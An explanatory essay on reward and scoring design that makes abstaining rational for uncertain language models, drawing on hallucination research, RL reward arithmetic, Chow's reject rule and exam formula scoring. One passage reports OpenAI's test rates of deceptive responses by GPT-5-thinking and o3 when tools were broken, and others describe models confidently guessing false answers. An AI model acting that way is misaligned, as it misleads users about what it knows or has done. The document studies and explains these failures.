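# Designing rewards that make abstaining rational when a model is unsure

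## Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

A large language model answers questions by producing text that is probable given its training data. When it lacks a fact, it may produce a plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination, or it may abstain, for example by writing "I don't know". Which it does depends partly on how people have scored it. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs over others, and they compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The obvious remedy is to score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions so that a model can expect to score higher by answering than by abstaining only when it is confident enough.

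### Two models on one test

SimpleQA is a benchmark of short factual questions. In 2025 OpenAI ran two of its small reasoning models on it without web access and reported the results in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

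o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher. The scores below, per 100 questions, also penalize errors. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The third row adds the larger GPT-5-thinking, using figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
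| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 15 | −65 |

The two small models swap places as soon as errors cost anything much. They draw level at λ = 2/49, or about a twenty-fifth of a point per error. The raw counts explain why. Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than its successor, and those extra attempts brought it two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. (The two models don't know exactly the same things, so this is rough accounting, but a success rate of about 4% is what guessing looks like.)

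In the third row, GPT-5-thinking gets more than twice as many questions right as its smaller counterpart but still scores lower at λ = 3, because its 40 errors lose 120 points and its correct answers earn only 55. Every score in the last column is negative, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat all three models with a score of zero. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the penalties were applied after the models had answered, and a model told the penalty beforehand might have answered fewer questions.

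### Why a guess never loses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech that *Nature* published in 2026, gives a general argument that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else, including abstaining, earns 0, the expected score of an answer is the probability that it is right. That probability is never below zero, so no answer does worse on average than abstaining. At least one of the plausible answers must be right, so the best guess has some chance above zero and does strictly better. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is right. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over a thousand such questions guessing earns about three points more on average than abstaining.

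Models do sometimes behave this way. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

The proof takes only a few lines, and Kalai and colleagues call it trivial. Its importance depends on whether the field really does grade this way, so they checked ten prominent benchmarks, drawn from two curated leaderboards and two influential stand-alone tests. Nine of the ten score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (hard science questions), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help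 the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could well score lower than an answer containing errors.

Ten benchmarks from mid-2025 are a small, hand-picked sample, and one of the two leaderboards had already stopped updating. Some other tests do reward abstaining. The bias benchmark BBQ, for example, contains many questions whose listed correct answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues accept that such tests exist, but they object to the headline scores that developers and customers use to rank models. If two models know the same things, but one signals its uncertainty while the other always guesses, the one that guesses ranks higher on nearly every chart that people look at. Adding one more specialised hallucination test does little to change that.

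The link from leaderboards to behaviour is weaker. A benchmark score does not alter a model's parameters, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk that shares the paper's title, describes the work as "entirely theoretical". Benchmarks can affect behaviour only through people who choose between versions of a model by their scores, which is plausible but hard to measure, or through training rewards that copy the benchmarks' rule, which is much easier to trace.

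### What a model cannot know, and whether it can tell

Models are left with facts to guess about because they don't learn everything in their training text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text spells well. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can know it only by having read and retained it. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule from the 1950s, gives a way to judge how much is missing. It says the chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If a birdwatcher's last hundred sightings include twenty species seen only once, about one in five of the next sightings should be a new species. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first applied this rule to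 language models, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends it to questions and "I don't know" replies. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

That prediction assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it holds with 70% confidence are right. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, since a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could predict text better by rescaling them. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by training very simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts while varying how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements climbed in a roughly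 straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The theory allows the rate to rise more slowly than the share because it subtracts miscalibration from its lower bound, and miscalibration also grew. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned small neural language models on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples. This made one model's calibration worse and cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%.

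The bound applies only to models that imitate their training text faithfully, and a model can escape it by giving up some calibration or by abstaining. Gaps in knowledge are unavoidable, but a model doesn't have to fill them with false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a table of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else.

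To abstain well, a model needs some internal sign of where its gaps are, and there is reason to think pretrained models have one. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after the reinforcement learning that followed. Calibration alone is not enough, because confidence must also differ between the questions a model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 99 of every 100 questions, 24 correctly and 75 incorrectly. If it had given every answer a confidence of 24%, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which 75 to withhold.

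### The same rule inside training

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, a program checks each answer. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and anything else earns 0, so accuracy-only grading directly determines how training changes the model's parameters. The method suits mathematics and coding, where a program can often check answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that it works only where such objective checking is possible.

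*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for the adjustment. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and gives each an "advantage", which is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*DeepDiver*, 2025). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

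Suppose a model samples eight answers to one question, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". Accuracy-only grading gives each right answer a reward of 1 and the other six 0, for an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73. Each wrong answer and each "I don't know" gets −0.58, so the algorithm penalizes an honest abstention exactly as much as a false answer.

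If only one of the eight is right, through luck, its advantage rises to +2.65, so a rare lucky guess is reinforced even more strongly. If none is right, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Under a right-or-wrong reward, then, an abstention can never score above its group's average, so training either discourages it or has no effect on it.

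If each wrong answer in the first group of eight instead scores −1, while right answers still earn 1 and abstentions 0, the group's average falls to −0.25. A reward with three values like this is called a ternary reward. "I don't know" is now above average, with an advantage of +0.30, compared with −0.90 for a wrong answer and +1.51 for a right one. That ordering seems right for a question on which only two of six attempts succeeded.

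Recent work on training models to abstain makes the same diagnosis. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, argues that the standard binary reward does not supervise abstention at all. *KARL* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which ordinary RLVR tended to raise models' confidence and make them abstain less. OpenAI's system card similarly warns that its models may learn overconfidence during reinforcement learning, even when their internal reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

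OpenAI trained GPT-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, with disabled browsing tools or missing files, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. In later tests with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 11% of the model's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% for the earlier o3. On questions about images that the testers had removed, the rates were 9% and 87%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the reward can't explain the whole gap, but the lower rates are what we would expect from the arithmetic.

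### The exam precedent and three different aims

Multiple-choice exams had this problem long before language models did. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a student who doesn't know the answer should always guess. The traditional remedy is formula scoring, which usually subtracts 1/(k−1) points for each wrong answer to a question with k options. With five options, a blind guess gains one point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, so it averages zero. Kalai and colleagues list exams that have penalized errors, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE.

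People penalise errors for different reasons, and a penalty that serves one purpose can interfere with another, so the exam formula may not suit models without changes.

Examiners mostly want to measure knowledge. Luck adds noise to scores, and formula scoring penalizes wrong answers to remove the average gain from blind guessing, so a candidate who knows nothing scores about zero on average. Examiners care little whether a candidate guesses or leaves a question blank, unless candidates who know the same amount respond differently to the penalty, because their scores then differ for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

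A developer who adds a penalty to training usually wants to change the model's behaviour so that fewer false answers reach users. The relevant measures are coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and conditional accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had 99% coverage and 24% conditional accuracy, while GPT-5-thinking-mini had 48% coverage and 46% conditional accuracy. A harsher penalty may raise conditional accuracy further but suppress some answers that would have been right. That may be a good trade for a product in which errors do serious harm, but the resulting score would be a misleading measure of what the model knows.

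Making a model's reports honest is a different goal again. The model writes its probability of being right beside each answer, and the test is whether those probabilities match its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam publishes this kind of calibration score alongside accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues explain why it can't replace a measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and wrote 0% beside each answer would have no calibration error, although every answer was false. A model that was always right and always wrote 0% would have the worst possible calibration error but no hallucinations. Abstentions give little information about confidence, because a user who reads "I don't know" can't tell whether the model's best guess had a 5% or a 45% chance of being right.

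## Calculating the penalty for a wrong answer

Someone who wants a model to withhold its doubtful answers has to decide how much doubt is too much. The three payoffs settle this. Suppose a right answer earns c points, an abstention earns a and a wrong answer earns w, and the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns pc + (1 − p)w on average, while abstaining earns a for certain. Answering therefore pays better when pc + (1 − p)w is greater than a, which rearranges to

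p > (a − w) / (c − w).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The threshold is zero when an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, as in accuracy-only grading, so the model should answer everything. It would rise to 100% if an abstention scored as much as a right answer, and the model should then abstain whenever it is unsure.

With payoffs of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, the threshold becomes t = λ/(1 + λ). A designer who starts with a threshold can set λ = t/(1 − t). The penalty λ equals the odds of the answer being right at the threshold, where the model should be indifferent between answering and abstaining. A 75% threshold means odds of three to one, so the penalty is 3. The table gives the average score for an answer at three levels of confidence. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain when the average is negative.

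| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 100%, reaching 99 at a 99% threshold. It is also easy to misjudge. OpenAI's 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3 (a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 67%).

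A 75% threshold applies to the least certain answer worth giving. Most answers should be more likely to be correct than that, so fewer than a quarter should be wrong. If the model is 80% sure of half the answers it gives and certain of the rest, its conditional accuracy is 90%. The threshold is therefore a minimum for conditional accuracy, as He, He and colleagues (2026) derive in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They stress that this describes an ideal case. A real model's confidence may not match its accuracy, and training may not teach it to follow the payoffs exactly.

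### Chow's reject rule

Engineers had this rule decades before language models existed. They used it in pattern recognition, where a program sorts inputs such as images into classes and may reject doubtful ones. The standard reference, C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gives the optimal rejection rule and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. No other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate.

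Chow's rule is usually stated with a cost of 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error and d for a rejection. The program should then classify an input only if its best guess has a probability above 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where the program answers only above 80%, which corresponds to a penalty of 4 in the notation used here. For arbitrary costs, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states the rule using the cost ratio (reject − correct)/(error − correct). This ratio equals 1 − t, the largest acceptable chance of error.

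Another objection in the 2018 paper is that the rule is optimal only for a program that knows the exact probabilities, which no real program does. That is true, but to apply the rule, a program only has to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. With a threshold of 80%, for example, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. A language model could therefore learn to abstain well without being able to put an accurate number on its confidence.

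### Penalising errors or giving credit for abstaining

Adding the same number to all three payoffs doesn't change the threshold, because the number cancels out of both a − w and c − w. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change it either. A penalty for wrong answers can therefore be converted into a credit for abstaining. For example, adding 3 to payoffs of +1, 0 and −3 gives 4, 3 and 0, and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. A wrong answer now scores 0, abstaining scores 0.75, and the threshold is still 75%. In general, a penalty of λ becomes an abstention credit of λ/(1 + λ), which equals t.

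Replacing the penalty of 3 for a wrong answer with a credit of 0.75 for abstaining keeps the three models from the SimpleQA comparison in the same order and shrinks the gaps between their scores by a factor of four. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini goes from −56 to 61, GPT-5-thinking from −65 to 58.75 and o4-mini from −201 to 24.75. A program that always abstains goes from 0 to 75 and still scores higher than all three.

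In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prefer a credit for abstaining because its meaning is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, a test-taker should guess when they are more than 75% likely to be right. The credit and the penalty are interchangeable for a test-taker who maximises the expected score, but a person who hates losing points might well treat them differently.

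Penalties and credits also stop being interchangeable when one test mixes several thresholds. Under penalties, a wrong answer scores 9 points below abstaining on a question with a 90% threshold, and 1 point below on a question with a 50% threshold. Under credits, the differences are 0.9 and 0.5. The model should make the same decision on each question under either scheme, but under penalties the 90% questions can dominate the total. The size of the rewards doesn't change the ideal decision, but it does affect training. When He and colleagues train a model on many thresholds at once, they multiply every payoff by 1 − t. A right answer then scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t, so no error loses more than one point.

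### Why the exam formula only deters blind guessing

Formula scoring, a method of marking multiple-choice exams, deducts 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer to a question with k options. Frary's 1988 teaching text for examiners, *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains where this penalty comes from. The people who devised the formula assumed that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. On that assumption, there are on average k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so the deductions cancel the point gained by luck.

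Suppose an examinee takes a test of 50 questions with five options each, and gets 25 right and 12 wrong. If all 12 errors came from blind guessing, the examinee probably guessed 15 times and got three right. The formula removes those three points, leaving 22. Before computers, scorers made the deduction by hand, and the US War Department's *Manual for the General Classification Tests* (1941) includes a table that lists one third of each number of wrong answers, which is the deduction for questions with four options.

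The assumption behind the formula describes test-takers poorly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". Many examinees who don't know an answer can still rule out an option or two, so guessing raises their expected score despite the penalty. In another of Frary's examples, an examinee eliminates one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. On average that yields five right and ten wrong, for a formula score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points more than leaving them all blank.

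Putting λ = 1/(k − 1) into λ/(1 + λ) gives a threshold of t = 1/k, which is the success rate of a blind guess. The probabilities of the k options add up to 1, so the most likely option always has a probability of at least 1/k. Choosing that option therefore never scores worse on average than leaving the question blank. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, a report for the US Air Force, found that under this formula skipping a question is as good as answering it only when every option looks equally likely, and is otherwise worse. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) reaches the same result for any test-taker who wants the highest expected score.

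Frary says that formula scoring is not meant to discourage guessing by someone who can eliminate an option. The module recommends instructions that the psychometrician Frederick Davis proposed in 1967, which tell examinees to answer if they can eliminate an option or even have a hunch, and to leave a question blank only if they would be guessing wildly.

The formula gives almost no penalty for the open-ended questions people usually ask language models. With four options, it subtracts a third of a point for a wrong answer. A question about someone's birthday has 365 possible answers, so it would subtract only 1/364, or about 0.003 points. When the answer could be any name or phrase, the number of options has no clear limit and the penalty shrinks towards zero.

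The standard exam formula deducts 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with k options, so the penalty shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, without a matching drop in guessing. Massengill and Shuford disputed the common belief that nobody can guess on a fill-in-the-blank test. A student who thinks of two possible answers can choose between them as if the question were multiple choice. A model that is 5% sure of a birthday is far above the 1-in-365 rate of random guessing, so under the formula it should give the date, though it will be wrong 19 times in 20.

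Massengill and Shuford also described a scoring system that does deter weak guesses by giving more than half a point for skipping, so a test-taker should skip unless one answer is clearly the most likely. Their worked example uses a credit of 0.75, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer. That figure doesn't depend on the number of options, so the same credit works on open-ended questions, but the designer then needs some other reason to choose 0.75 over 0.6 or 0.9.

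### Working out a penalty from costs

The obvious basis for the penalty is what each outcome costs the people who use the answer. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) propose setting a dollar price on an error and on an abstention, equal to what the organisation using the model would pay to avoid one. They suggest that an error might cost more than $100 in a hospital's medical notes and perhaps $1 in an online shop's search engine.

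To turn such prices into a penalty, combine the two formulas above:

λ = (cost of a wrong answer − cost of an abstention) / (cost of an abstention − cost of a right answer).

The top line is what the user loses when the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The bottom line is what the user gains when it answers correctly instead of abstaining.

In an invented case, a repair firm's technicians, whose time costs $1 a minute, ask a model for part numbers. Whenever the model gives a number, the technician spends a minute checking it against a picture in the catalogue, so even a right answer costs $1. If the model abstains, the technician looks the part up in the manual, which takes six minutes and costs $6. The check catches half of the wrong answers, and each of these costs $7, for the check and then the manual. Each wrong answer that the check misses leads to a wrong order and costs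 $35 in all. The average wrong answer therefore costs $21.

The penalty is (21 − 6)/(6 − 1) = 3, and the threshold is 75%. If the model is 60% sure of a part number, answering costs 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $21 = $9 on average and abstaining costs $6, so it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, answering costs 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $21 = $5 on average, so it should answer. The expected scores in the table at the start of the section, −0.60 and +0.20 points, lead to the same decisions, with each point worth $5.

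A designer who thinks only about the damage from errors will get this wrong, because the other two costs matter as much:

| Change to the case | Average cost of a wrong answer | Penalty λ | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21.00 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Technicians don't check answers | $34.00 | 4.7 | 82% |
| The check catches 90% of errors | $9.80 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Looking a part up costs $16, not $6 | $26.00 | 0.7 | 40% |

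Without the check, even the 80% answer is no longer worth giving. With a better check or a slower manual, the 60% answer becomes worth giving. In the last row, the penalty is lower even though a wrong answer is worse than before, because abstaining is also worse and the penalty is measured relative to abstaining.

Real costs are much harder to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They use an average payout of about $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two thirds of lawsuits, and an error in one diagnosis out of 100. By these figures, about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the average cost of an error is $333. They also round this to "about $1,000", three times what their formula gives. If a right answer costs nothing and an abstention leads to a $50 review by a doctor, the confidence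 threshold for answering is 85% at $333 per error and 95% at $1,000, and the penalty rises from 5.7 to 19.

Neither figure counts the harm to patients who never sue. The penalty reflects what an error costs the hospital, and a patient would presumably set it higher.

### Whose costs, and how many penalties?

The main objection to basing penalties on real harm is that the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Kalai and colleagues accept in their OpenAI preprint that an ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but call this impractical for that reason. To adapt one of their examples, an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave, only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer best, no answer next and a wrong answer worst. Any penalty above zero fits that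 ranking, so the ranking allows every confidence threshold between 0 and 100%.

The objection is right about the difficulty, but leaving costs out of a scoring rule doesn't avoid the problem. Accuracy-only grading sets the penalty for an error at zero. At the repair firm, a model following that rule would give a part number it was only 10% sure of, at an average cost of $19 instead of $6. The "net score", a recent measure that subtracts one point per error, sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question. Kalai and colleagues consider this penalty arguably better than zero but not right everywhere.

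A rough estimate of the costs is also useful, because setting the threshold slightly wrong adds little to the average cost. If the repair firm's designer sets the threshold a little too low and the model answers when 70% sure, the average cost is $7, a dollar more than abstaining. Zellinger and Thomson advise people who are unsure of their costs to repeat the calculation over a range of plausible prices. In their comparisons of models, the best choice often stayed the same over a wide range of prices.

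Variation in the harm errors do is a more serious problem than uncertainty about it. If nobody can tell in advance which errors will be most harmful, the designer can base a single penalty on the average harm, and no other scheme would do better. But if the questions where errors are more harmful can be recognised in advance, a single penalty is wrong for both kinds of question. Suppose the right confidence threshold is 50% for cheap parts and 90% for brake parts. With a compromise of 75%, the model withholds the cheap part numbers it is 60% sure of and gives out the brake part numbers it is 80% sure of.

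*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked models to pick the correct legal holding (the point of law that a court decided) from a list, or to say that none was correct. On the 1,670 questions where the correct holding was missing, GPT-4o-mini chose a wrong one 85.6% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 37.8%. The general language models each offered one fixed balance between wrong citations and unnecessary reviews by a lawyer. The study also tested specialised decision models that give a probability for "none of these", and a law firm using one could adjust that balance by moving the threshold on this probability.

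A penalty fixed during training has the same limitation. He and colleagues describe it as a single risk preference, and changing it generally means retraining the model or switching to another. The alternative is to state the penalty in the question and have the model adapt, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. For a benchmark, this largely answers the objection about costs, since according to OpenAI's preprint the stated thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary or even random and still give an objective test. One model can be the best at every stated threshold by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. If the threshold is unstated, a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Averaging scores over many thresholds also rewards accurate confidence at every level.

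For a product with one narrow use, like the part-number assistant, a single penalty based on rough cost estimates should be enough. A general-purpose model needs to handle several penalties. He and colleagues report being the first to train a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt specifies, but Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify one. The developer still has to estimate the costs and choose a default for users who don't.

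## How exam-takers respond to penalties

A penalty of λ points sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ) only for someone who wants the highest expected score and knows how likely each answer is to be right. Many exam-takers dislike losing a point more than they like gaining one, and many misjudge their chances. Two students who know the same amount can therefore need quite different levels of confidence before they answer. Psychologists and economists have studied these behaviors for decades but still disagree about how large the penalty should be, or whether exams should have one.

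### How loss aversion moves the threshold

On an exam with four options per question and the standard penalty of a third of a point, the neutral threshold is 25%, the success rate of a blind guess. If a student gives a lost point 2.25 times the weight of a gained one, a standard estimate of loss aversion, the penalty feels like 0.75 points and the threshold rises to 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. Loss aversion is a central idea of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options.

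If losses weigh ℓ times as much as gains, the threshold is ℓλ/(1 + ℓλ). The last column below gives the average number of points the student gives up by leaving a question blank when their confidence is just below that threshold.

| Penalty λ | Neutral threshold | Threshold if losses weigh 2.25 times as much | Points forgone per blank, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 43% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 0.38 |
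| 3 | 75% | 87% | 0.48 |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 0.53 |

Under the standard penalty, a loss-averse student who is 40% sure of each of ten answers leaves them all blank and so gives up an average of two points.

Suppose the examiner instead gives a quarter of a point for each blank and nothing for a wrong answer. No outcome is now a loss, so the weight of 2.25 on losses no longer applies and the threshold for answering returns to 25%. This works only if the student counts from zero. A student who treats the quarter point as already earned will see a wrong answer as losing 0.25 and a right one as gaining 0.75, which puts the threshold back at 43%.

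The examiner could also tell students that they start with full marks and lose 1 point for each blank and 1⅓ for each error. Every outcome except a right answer is then a loss. The extra weight people give to losses applies to both blanks and errors, so it cancels out and the threshold for answering is again 25%. Prospect theory predicts that the threshold will fall slightly below that, because people tend to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss.

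*Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* (2002) reports experiments in which people read about imaginary tests and said how certain they would need to be before answering. They were more willing to guess when they expected a low grade, or when the scoring rule made them think in terms of losses. A final experiment found the same pattern in a task that resembled a real test.

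Risk aversion, by contrast, can apply to the final mark as a whole. Suppose a student values a total score by its square root, so each extra mark is worth less than the last. If a wrong answer loses a third of a mark, a student with one mark in hand should answer only when at least 31% confident. With 20 marks in hand, the threshold falls to 25.3%, close to the 25% for a risk-neutral student. On a long exam, moderate caution about the final mark should therefore hardly change anyone's decisions, and a large shift suggests that the student is judging each question as a separate gamble.

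A pass mark can even reverse the effect. A student who is one mark short with one question left should answer it, however unsure they are, because failing by slightly more makes no difference.

### When a credit and a penalty are equivalent

Specialists in testing have usually regarded penalties for errors and credits for blanks as equivalent. In *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, the economists María Paz Espinosa and Javier Gardeazabal prove that this holds only for risk-neutral students, who care about their expected score and nothing else. (They published a version of the work in 2013 as *Do students behave rationally in multiple-choice tests?*)

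On an exam of 40 four-option questions, a wrong answer leaves the total 1⅓ points lower than a right one if wrong answers lose ⅓ point, but only 1 point lower if blank answers earn credit instead. The highest possible total is 40 under both rules, so each guess puts more of the final mark at stake under the penalty. Risk-neutral students respond the same way to both rules, but risk-averse students will usually leave more questions blank under the penalty.

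Espinosa and Gardeazabal also show that examiners can make the rules equivalent for risk-averse students by modifying them. In this example, the examiner could give 1⅓ points for a right answer, ⅓ for a blank and 0 for an error, then subtract 13⅓ from the total. Any set of answers would earn the same total as under the penalty, so a student who cares only about the final mark has no reason to behave differently, whatever their attitude to risk.

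Espinosa and Gardeazabal ran a field experiment with students taking multiple-choice exams. The number of questions left blank depended on the scoring rule and on the students' knowledge and gender, and they attribute the differences between rules to risk aversion. When they reworded the penalty as a credit but kept the totals the same, students left about as many questions blank as before. This is evidence against loss aversion on each question, because students who skipped questions to avoid deductions should have answered more once there were none. Most of the 2002 experiments used imaginary tests, and students may do the arithmetic more carefully when a grade depends on it.

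### The dispute over the size of the penalty

Any penalty for errors removes some of the luck from scores, but it also takes marks from students who are too cautious. Researchers have simulated this tradeoff and reached very different conclusions.

Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, favour a relatively high penalty for wrong answers. They used item response theory to model a student's chance of answering correctly, based on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and assumed that each student decides when to answer optimally given their attitude to risk. In their model, the penalty put risk-averse students at a disadvantage, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error the penalty prevented. The result held whether knowledge was partial or all-or-nothing, when risk aversion varied with knowledge, and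 when the exam had a pass mark.

Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, conclude that any penalty harms both test-takers and examiners. They also started from item response theory, but their simulated test-takers followed prospect theory, so they were loss-averse and misjudged probabilities. The penalty always lowered these test-takers' scores too much, especially for the most risk-averse and loss-averse. For examiners, heavier penalties made the scores more biased and more variable.

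In *How to score a multiple choice test?*, presented by the Paris School of Economics, Direr models exam scoring and finds that the best scheme depends on the length of the test. In the model, a blank should earn a positive mark on a short test, so that unsure candidates skip questions, and a negative mark on a long one, so that they answer. Counting only right answers becomes efficient above about 80 questions. On average, a test scored that way or by ordinary formula scoring would need about 30% more questions to match the accuracy of Direr's best scheme.

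Suppose a student is 40% sure of each of several four-option questions, and a wrong answer loses a third of a point. Answering earns 0.2 points per question on average, which is a fair measure of the student's partial knowledge. Luck moves the score away from that average, but the error per question tends to shrink as the test gets longer, whereas skipping leaves the score 0.2 points per question too low however long the test is.

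| Questions the student is 40% sure of | Average squared error if the student answers | Squared error if the student skips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 16.0 |
| 40 | 17.1 | 64.0 |

Good and bad luck partly cancel over many questions, but the marks lost by skipping keep adding up. The examiner therefore gets a more accurate score if the student skips when there are five such questions, but answers when there are twenty. A credit of 0.2 for each blank would correct this student's score exactly, but it would give too much credit to someone who was only 25% sure and too little to someone who was 60% sure, because the examiner can't tell from a blank how sure a student was.

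Direr and Budescu and Bo all assume that candidates are loss-averse, so loss aversion alone doesn't explain their disagreement. *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, an earlier account of Direr's model, treats loss aversion as an advantage because it leads candidates to leave out answers that would mostly add noise. Budescu and Bo, who vary the penalty for errors, count this reluctance to answer as a harm. In Direr's model, the examiner sets the marks for errors and blanks together, so the examiner can compensate candidates who skip questions.

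*Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* aims to minimize the average squared difference between scores and abilities. An examiner using that standard will accept some unfairness to cautious candidates in return for less noise. Budescu and Bo instead treat the marks a test-taker unfairly loses as a harm in itself. An exam board that has to defend individual results may care more about those losses, while a researcher comparing large groups may care more about noise.

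Some critics would abandon penalties. In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel argue that suitable instructions are very hard to write for people who misjudge their chances or have goals other than the highest expected score. Advising them to answer whenever they have partial knowledge usually helps, but it can mislead some of them. Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only right answers, because everyone should then answer every question, and differences in willingness to guess or self-knowledge matter much less. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, go further and call formula scoring "irrational".

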